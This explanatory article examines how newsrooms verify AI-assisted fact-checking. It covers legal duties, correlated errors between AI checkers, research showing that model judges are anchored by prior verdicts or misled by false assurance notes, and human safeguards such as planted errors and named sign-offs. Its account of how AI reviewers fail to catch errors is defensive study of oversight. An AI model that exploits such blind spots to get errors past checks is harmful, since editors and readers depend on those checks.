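English law is stricter on publishers. A claimant does not have to prove that the publisher was careless, and repeating someone else's allegation is generally no defence. Under the Defamation Act 2013, a publisher can defend a story on a matter of public interest if it reasonably believed that publishing it was in the public interest. Whether that belief was reasonable can depend heavily on the steps reporters took to verify the story. An AI check might be one of those steps, but a verdict nobody examined would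 be poor evidence of a reasonable belief.

### What newsrooms and press regulators require

Newsroom policies generally leave responsibility with people. Bloomberg News holds every journalist responsible for every word they publish and publishes nothing without human oversight, its head of editorial standards told CJR. This rule gives journalists the duty to catch errors, but it doesn't by itself determine which of them should open the source when several handle a story.

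Reuters puts more responsibility on management. A committee chaired by its editor-in-chief meets monthly to review the AI tools that staff use or build, gives feedback before approving them, and can shut them down. The committee oversees decisions that an individual reporter can't control, such as which tool the newsroom adopts, but it can't review a chatbot that a reporter uses without telling anyone.

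Most newsroom AI policies are less specific. CNTI reviewed research covering 97 newsroom policies and found that few include clear oversight. Some refer to "proper" or "appropriate" uses without defining them, and few give practical guidance on tools made by other companies. Many of these policies date from the early years of generative AI, so newsrooms may have improved them since.

Claudia Báez, a member of CNTI's working group, writes that journalists in Latin American newsrooms often use personal AI accounts without oversight, while human review remains an idea rather than a safeguard. She cites the Colombian newspaper El Espectador, where AI-generated misinformation went unnoticed for months.

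A policy can also protect the employer at the expense of individual journalists. CNTI notes that researchers have found that newsroom rules on social media sometimes did this. An AI policy could have the same effect if it required reporters to verify everything but gave them no time to do so. After an error, managers could point to the rule the reporter had broken.

Tav Klitgaard, who runs the Danish news company Zetland, told CJR that he doubted anyone looked at its AI policy and that ingrained editorial ethics mattered more. Relying on shared ethics may work in a small newsroom where colleagues discuss their methods, but a new freelancer may know neither the policy nor the culture, as Crikey discovered.

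Press regulators hold publishers responsible for what they publish. In Britain, the Independent Press Standards Organisation holds its member publications to the Editors' Code, which requires them to take care not to publish inaccurate information and to correct significant inaccuracies promptly and with due prominence. The duty is the same whether the mistake came from a reporter, an agency or an AI tool. A newspaper that relied on an AI verdict would have to show that this counted as taking care, which would be easier if someone had looked at the evidence behind the verdict.

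## What makes a second check independent, and which safeguards work

A newspaper that has to show it took care can point out that two people, or a person and an AI tool, checked the story. The value of the second check depends on how often it catches errors the first one missed.

### The arithmetic of two checks

Suppose two checkers each miss 20% of false claims. If their misses are unrelated, the second checker also misses 20% of the false claims that got past the first, so 4% pass both (20% × 20%). If the second checker instead sees the first one's verdict and usually goes along with it, they might miss 80% of what the first missed. Then 16% of false claims pass both (20% × 80%), only slightly fewer than the 20% that would pass a single check.

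*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives a general formula for the share of false claims that two checkers both miss. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares that each checker misses, and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)). The correlation is 0 when the misses are unrelated and 1 when both checkers miss exactly the same claims.

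| Second checker (the first misses 20%) | Correlation | False claims that pass both |
|---|---|---|
| Misses 20%, unrelated to the first | 0 | 4.0% |
| Misses 20%, AI model from another family | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| Misses 20%, AI model from the same family | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| Misses 10%, AI model from the same family | 0.36 | 6.3% |
| Misses 20%, mostly follows the first | 0.75 | 16.0% |

Gorbett and colleagues measured the correlations of 0.26 and 0.36, which are averages across pairs of language models. A family is one developer's line of related models. In this example, a second checker from the same family that is more accurate than the first helps more than one from another family that is only as accurate as the first, provided the correlation stays the same.

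Two checkers can miss the same false claims even if they never communicate. Suppose half of the false claims are easy and both checkers catch all of them, while each misses 40% of the hard half. Each checker then misses 20% of all false claims, and both miss 16% of the hard ones, or 8% of all false claims. Checkers with different strengths can do better. A reporter who phones the fire service will tend to miss different things from a colleague who compares the video with satellite pictures.

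### How a second check loses its independence

The second checker may see the first verdict. In the alien-medicine experiment, seeing it made people accept more of the AI's errors. AI systems have a similar weakness. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which a model acting as a judge shifted its score towards one it had been shown, even after being told to ignore it.

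Both checkers may also rely on the same source, as the reporter and the union official did when they had read the same post. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026) describes four AI systems that extracted loan conditions from company filings. The researcher examined 16 conditions that all four had missed. The misses came from rules that the systems shared, such as which passages to select and which kinds of clause to record. None happened because the systems overlooked a clause they had been given. A fifth system with the same rules would probably have missed these conditions too.

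A third way is to use two similar models, which may have learned the same error from similar training data. Finally, one checker may assume that the other has done the work, as the Chicago Sun-Times did with its syndicator. The second check then catches nothing, and all 20% get through.

### How often language models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random picks among the three wrong options would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

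Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because some wrong answers are plausible enough to mislead people too. The 60% figure also doesn't measure how often both models are wrong. Two very accurate models could share most of their mistakes and still let very few through.

Polling many models doesn't provide independent checks when the models make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the correct answer on 98.4% of questions, but the majority vote did not reliably select it.

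*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) points out that choosing among models' answers cannot help when all of them are wrong. That happened on 5.2% of problems in a mathematics test and on none of 130 science questions. The potential gain from a second model therefore varies a lot by subject, and nobody seems to have measured it for breaking news.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another, then converted the overlap in their errors into a number of independent votes. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation *r*, that number is *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). Here *r* was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, even a thousand judges would be worth fewer than 2.6.

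When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Agreement was still informative, since the majority was wrong on 36.9% of the items where the panel disagreed. But an editor who sees nine matching verdicts might reasonably expect an error rate far below 9%.

Kohli estimates that panels of people are equivalent to 4 to 5.8 independent votes. The estimate draws ten answers at random for each item from a pool of 100, so it ignores habits a person carries from one item to the next. The items were also often ambiguous, and the correct answer was whatever most of the 100 people chose. On clear factual claims, the models might overlap less.

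Buying the second tool from a different company is weak protection against shared errors, though newsrooms often hope it will prevent them. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 openly available models, using two methods to read each model's judgement from its internal activity. With one method, pairs from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% for pairs from different families. With the other, the figures were 8.4% for same-family pairs and 8.9% for different-family pairs. A second vendor may still be worth having for other reasons.

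### When AI checks AI

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested AI review on 150 errors planted in computer code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of them with a review by a different model raised this to 56.7%, which still left more than two in five errors undetected. Two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer.

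Pavlíček and colleagues ran a test closer to a newsroom check, using 300 real claims that fact-checkers had already investigated. Every system received the same evidence. A single small model gave the correct verdict on 186 claims. Having that model judge each claim five times and taking a vote raised this to 196. They also built a "Tribunal", in which models argued for and against a claim and another model audited their evidence. Using the Tribunal's verdict whenever it reached one, and the small model's otherwise, gave 195 correct verdicts at a similar cost to the vote.

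Using an auditor from another model family didn't make its errors more independent of the single model's. Across the models tested, letting the Tribunal overrule the first verdict improved accuracy by 3 to 10 percentage points, but the Tribunal also overturned 4% to 5% of correct verdicts.

The content of the first tool's report may also matter. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, gave language models computer code to check for security flaws, along with notes from an analysis program. Notes falsely stating that the code contained a safety check cut the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. False warnings that a check was missing never significantly reduced accuracy, apparently because the models searched the code for the check and found it.

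A newsroom agent might likewise accept a detector's verdict of "authentic" but question a verdict of "manipulated". Nobody seems to have tested this on news, where rechecking may be harder than rereading a few lines of code.

Telling the models to be sceptical didn't reliably help. Liu and Gao got a better result by having a model verify each note separately and then showing which notes had failed. This raised one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points. A second model's gain was smaller and could have been due to chance.

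Some checks don't need a language model. In the Tribunal, ordinary code confirms that every quotation appears in the passage it cites. This would catch a quotation that the AI had made up, however fluent the answer, but it can't establish whether the quotation means what the writer claims.

*Redaksjonen må eie arbeidsflyten, ikke bare testen* (Vold, 2026), an opinion piece by the editor of the small Norwegian newspaper Fjell-Ljom, describes this problem with invented quotations. When the newspaper asked a model to summarise the minutes of a meeting, the summary several times included quotations, although the minutes contained none. Adding a step in which the model checks the quotations in its own answer reduced the problem. An exact text search of the minutes would be a more independent check, and it takes less than a second.

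### VG's second model

At VG, Norway's largest newspaper, an AI model suggests a headline, search terms and other details for each of about 200 new articles a day. A second model reviews each suggestion before any journalist sees it. In October 2026, the second model rejected about one in six attempts across all the newsrooms that use the system, according to Trattner. A journalist checks the suggestions that pass, and in some newsrooms an editor does too.

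The figure shows that the second model does more than approve everything, and that journalists were spared a lot of suggestions that it judged inadequate. It doesn't show how many of the rejected attempts were wrong, or how many faulty ones got through. Two very different systems could produce the same rejection rate:

| Out of 1,200 attempts | Few faults, good checker | Many faults, weak checker |
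|---|---|---|
| Faulty attempts | 120 | 360 |
| Faulty attempts rejected | 108 | 180 |
| Good attempts rejected | 92 | 20 |
| Attempts accepted | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Faulty share of accepted attempts | 1.2% | 18% |

These numbers are invented, but some real checkers also reject more good work than bad. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) tested a rule that required a language model and a smaller specialised model to agree on scientific claims. With three language models, the rule fixed 11, 29 and 77 wrong verdicts but overrode 133, 145 and 178 correct ones.

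Finding out which column is closer to the truth would require checking a sample of accepted attempts as well as rejected ones. Recording why each attempt failed would also help. *GauntletScore*, a multi-stage fact-checking system, traced each of its 29,320 verdicts to the stage that decided it.

The one-in-six figure is also a share of attempts, so it overstates the share of articles affected if some articles needed several tries. VG's second model reviews headlines and search terms for articles that journalists have already reported. Comparing a headline with an article is much easier than finding out how many people died in a fire, so the figure can't be used to estimate how well a second model would catch wrong fact-checking verdicts.

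### Newsrooms run largely by agents

At VG, people still do the final check on the output, but some new outlets have removed that step. Kahn (2026) interviewed five people behind these outlets for the Reuters Institute's *Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents*, which cites a database that lists about 30 such projects worldwide.

At the Italian site Redazione Zero, two agents gather news each morning, one using a model from Anthropic and the other a model from OpenAI. The system selects and writes the stories, and separate AI verifiers can block publication if they find an error. The publisher, Emilio Salmeri, sets the rules and accepts responsibility for the stories, but doesn't read them before they appear. The site avoids some of the most dangerous subjects by banning crime and court reporting.

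Two news-gathering agents may find different stories, but they are not independent sources. If both read a news agency's report with the wrong death toll, they will give the same wrong figure, and a verifier that searches the same web may find only copies of that report.

The site has published four corrections, one involving a misinterpreted fact-check, according to *AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents are already publishing news* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). An AI system drafted this summary of Kahn's article, and a person edited it. The number of corrections doesn't give an error rate. No editor reads the stories before publication, so the site may depend on readers to notice mistakes. Readers can challenge an article and get a response within 48 hours.

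RuntimeWire, an American outlet, keeps a person at the start of the process. In the summer of 2026 its founder, Ryan Merket, spotted a disclosure by OpenAI in the live transcript of a security conference. He decided it was news and fed the transcript to his AI agents, which compared it with official materials and existing records. The story went out about six minutes later, three hours before Wired's. The case suited a quick check because OpenAI had made the disclosure itself and the agents had documents to compare it with.

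Other outlets keep more human review. Moj Kraj in Croatia produces about 100 drafts a day, of which only 20 to 30 score high enough for publication. Its rejection rate is much higher than VG's, but neither rate measures the accuracy of the drafts that remain. At Montreal's Journal Métro, the editor-in-chief is the only human hire. He verifies every AI-written draft himself, with nobody else to catch the errors he misses.

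### Which safeguards researchers have tested

No randomised trial seems to have tested any of the following safeguards on working journalists who received wrong AI verdicts. Researchers have tested some on other people, and newsrooms have adopted others without measuring their effect. The times are rough estimates, except those for the reporter's review, which come from an editor at Bergens Tidende.

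| Safeguard | Evidence from newsrooms | Evidence from elsewhere | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record one's own judgement first | None | Experiments with the public and some professionals | About 1 minute per claim |
| Show evidence without a verdict | None | Experiment with online workers | 3 to 10 minutes per claim |
| Have the tool ask questions | None | Experiment with the public | 1 to 3 minutes per claim |
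| Plant known errors | None | Used in airport security | 10 minutes per planted error |
| Limit review volume | In use at Scroll | Indirect | No extra time, but less output |
| Have the original reporter check | One editor's estimates | None | Seconds to 2 minutes per item |
| Sample outputs for patterns | Recommended by newsroom AI leads | Used to audit a medical AI system | 5 to 10 minutes per sampled item |
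| Name a person for each check | In use in various forms | Experiments on accountability | Under 1 minute per check |

### Recording a judgement before seeing the verdict

An editor who writes down her own judgment, such as "probably false, no official source", before she opens the fact-checking tool can compare it with the tool's verdict and look again if the two differ. Psychologists call steps like this cognitive forcing, because they make people think before they can take the easy answer.

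The best-known test is *To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos. They asked 199 people online to change ingredients in meals to reduce carbohydrates, with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants had to decide before they saw the advice, some had to wait for it, and others saw it only if they asked. Together, these groups followed wrong advice less often than people who got the advice and an explanation immediately. But people liked the most effective designs least, and the benefit went mainly to those who enjoy effortful thinking.

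A later study by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, *Who Goes First?* (2022), tested the idea on 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. So recording an answer first can reduce automation bias but make people more stubborn about their own judgment. The extra step didn't make the task take longer.

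This safeguard fails if the editor has nothing to base a judgement on. Ten minutes after an explosion, her guess about the death toll is worth little, and writing it down may make her cling to it. She could instead record what evidence she has and what is missing. On a busy shift, she may also type anything just to reach the next screen. Forming an opinion first may not preserve her skill either, since participants in the MIT study did so throughout and still got worse at judging new items immediately after using AI.

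### Showing evidence without a verdict

A tool could return only the passages it found, with no verdict, so the journalist would have to read some of them before deciding.

Pavlíček and colleagues cite an experiment by Chenglei Si and colleagues, with 80 online workers, in which readers who saw a convincing but wrong explanation did worse than readers who saw nothing, and retrieved passages were the safer aid. On average, people were about equally accurate with explanations and with passages, but they worked faster with explanations. A newsroom that switched from explanations to passages would therefore check claims more slowly but be better protected when the tool is wrong.

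Three 200-word passages take about two and a half minutes to read at 240 words a minute, and opening the originals takes longer. Whether people make that effort depends on how hard it is. Liu and Gao cite research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the AI's answer was easy compared with doing the task alone. A passage with the relevant sentence highlighted should therefore work better than a link to a 90-page report.

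But the tool still selects the passages the reader sees. If it retrieves five copies of the false post and misses the fire service's statement, a careful reader will reach the wrong conclusion even though the tool gave no verdict.

### Tools that ask questions

A tool could display a question, such as "Did the union official see the deaths confirmed, or did he read the post?", instead of the answer "true". The reporter would still have to find the answer, and the question might remind her of a check she had forgotten.

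*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* cites research in which people accepted what an AI system confidently told them because it sounded knowledgeable. Valdemar Danry, a co-author of that paper, and other colleagues had earlier asked 204 people to judge whether short arguments were logically sound (*Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, 2023). People spotted more flawed arguments when an AI system framed its explanation as a question than when it told them the problem.

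In that experiment the AI was always right, so its questions were about real flaws. A tool that analyzes the claim incorrectly might produce a question about the age of the video and none about the false death toll. The reporter would then make an error of omission, just as if the tool had failed to flag the toll. Questions also take time to answer, and reporters will soon ignore a tool that produces the same five for every claim.

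### Planting known errors

Reviewers rarely learn what they missed. A newsroom could test how many errors they catch by adding a few wrong verdicts to the review queue, such as a known fake that the detector has supposedly rated "authentic". Telling reviewers the answers afterwards would also give them the feedback that helped people in experiments learn when an AI assistant was unreliable.

Airports do something similar. Software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage, then tells the screener that the threat was artificial. One reason is that people overlook things they seldom see. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed this in 2005 by asking volunteers to find tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Journalists using a very accurate AI may have the same problem, and a filter like VG's,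 if it works, will make faults even rarer.

Small tests give rough results. A reviewer who catches 16 of 20 planted errors has a catch rate of 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 58% to 92%. If the reviewer catches 80 of 100, the interval narrows to about 71% to 87%. At ten minutes to prepare and review each error, a hundred would take nearly 17 hours, so a newsroom would probably have to pool results across a desk and several months. Pooling would also make the exercise feel less like a trap for individuals.

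Planted errors must resemble real ones, because reviewers who learn to spot clumsy fakes may do well on the test and still miss a plausible but wrong date. A planted error could also get published, so the publishing system has to block every test item automatically.

### Limiting how much people review

A limit like Scroll's gives reviewers more time for each item. A reviewer with four hours has eight minutes per item to check 30 items, but only two minutes per item to check 120, which isn't enough to reach a source by phone.

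The evidence for such limits is indirect. It comes from the time-pressure experiments, which had mixed results and used short countdowns rather than long shifts.

Limiting how much each person reviews takes no extra time, but it means some work either isn't published or is published without review. Publishing without review would defeat the purpose, so the newsroom also has to limit how much it produces. If the limit is a number of items, a three-line summary counts the same as a long investigation. A limit based on expected checking time would be fairer, although someone would first have to measure how long checks take.

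### Leaving the check to the reporter who did the work

A reporter can quickly check an AI summary of her own story, as at Bergens Tidende, but she is much less likely to notice mistakes she made herself. If she misheard "two" as "twelve", the story and the summary will match, and she will approve both. Her check can catch errors the AI introduced, but an independent check of the story needs somebody else. She can also miss the AI's errors, as the Sacramento Bee's reporters did when they overlooked a mistake in an AI version of their own work.

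When an AI fact-checks a claim that nobody on the staff has reported, the closest equivalent is to send the verdict to the colleague who knows the subject best. A health reporter may spot at once that a hospital figure counts beds rather than patients, while a general editor might need half an hour.

### Sampling outputs for patterns

Some faults can't be detected from a single item. James Fletcher, who leads work on responsible AI at the BBC, told the Reuters Institute that one translated text can't show whether a tool uses male pronouns too often, but 10,000 can. Kasper Lindskow, head of AI at the Danish publisher JP/Politikens, recommends having people look across the output as well as review individual items. Such a review might show a newsroom that its fact-checking tool is reliable on economic statistics but accepts old videos as new.

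The sample has to include items that the tool accepted. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes an efficient way to choose them. A stronger AI model re-examined 300 claims that the original system had accepted, and disagreed about 11. A clinical expert then judged those 11 and a random 89 of the other 289, without seeing either system's verdict. To estimate the overall miss rate, each of the 89 has to count for about three claims, because together they represent all 289.

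A newsroom could do the same in a day or two, at five to ten minutes per item. If the expert found no errors in a simple random sample of 100, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%. Sampling also usually happens after publication, so it improves later checks but doesn't help stories that are already out.

The people who judge the sample can also be wrong. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* describes research in which two experts judged whether replacement text kept the meaning of 100 quotations and disagreed on 17. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK had similar trouble in an investigation that used satellite images and AI to map the loss of nature in Europe. One of its leaders, Anne Linn Kumano-Ensby, said human quality control brought in too much "noise", which the team then had to clean up (Aarli-Grøndalen, 2026, *Advarer mot enkel KI-kontroll i gravejournalistikk*).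 She concluded that journalists need to understand the methods before they can check the findings. Having two people judge part of the sample separately would at least show how often they differ.

### Naming the person who did each check

A note such as "Death toll: phoned fire service 4.25 p.m., no figure given, M. Khan" takes less than a minute to write. The next editor can see from it what still needs checking and can no longer assume that somebody else has done it. The note is also a record for anyone who later has to trace an error.

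No study seems to have tested this in a newsroom. Judging by Skitka's accountability experiments, it should help if people feel answerable for accuracy and not just for speed. But naming someone as responsible for a story doesn't mean that person has checked it. Merket puts his byline on every RuntimeWire story, and Salmeri accepts the consequences of what Redazione Zero publishes without having read the stories beforehand.

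If a newsroom asks only for initials, a busy editor can sign off on thirty AI verdicts in a minute, and her signature will mainly show whom to blame. Asking her to name the source she consulted makes it harder to sign without checking. If she can name only the AI tool, the desk knows that nobody has verified the claim independently, and it can hold the story or phone someone to check.
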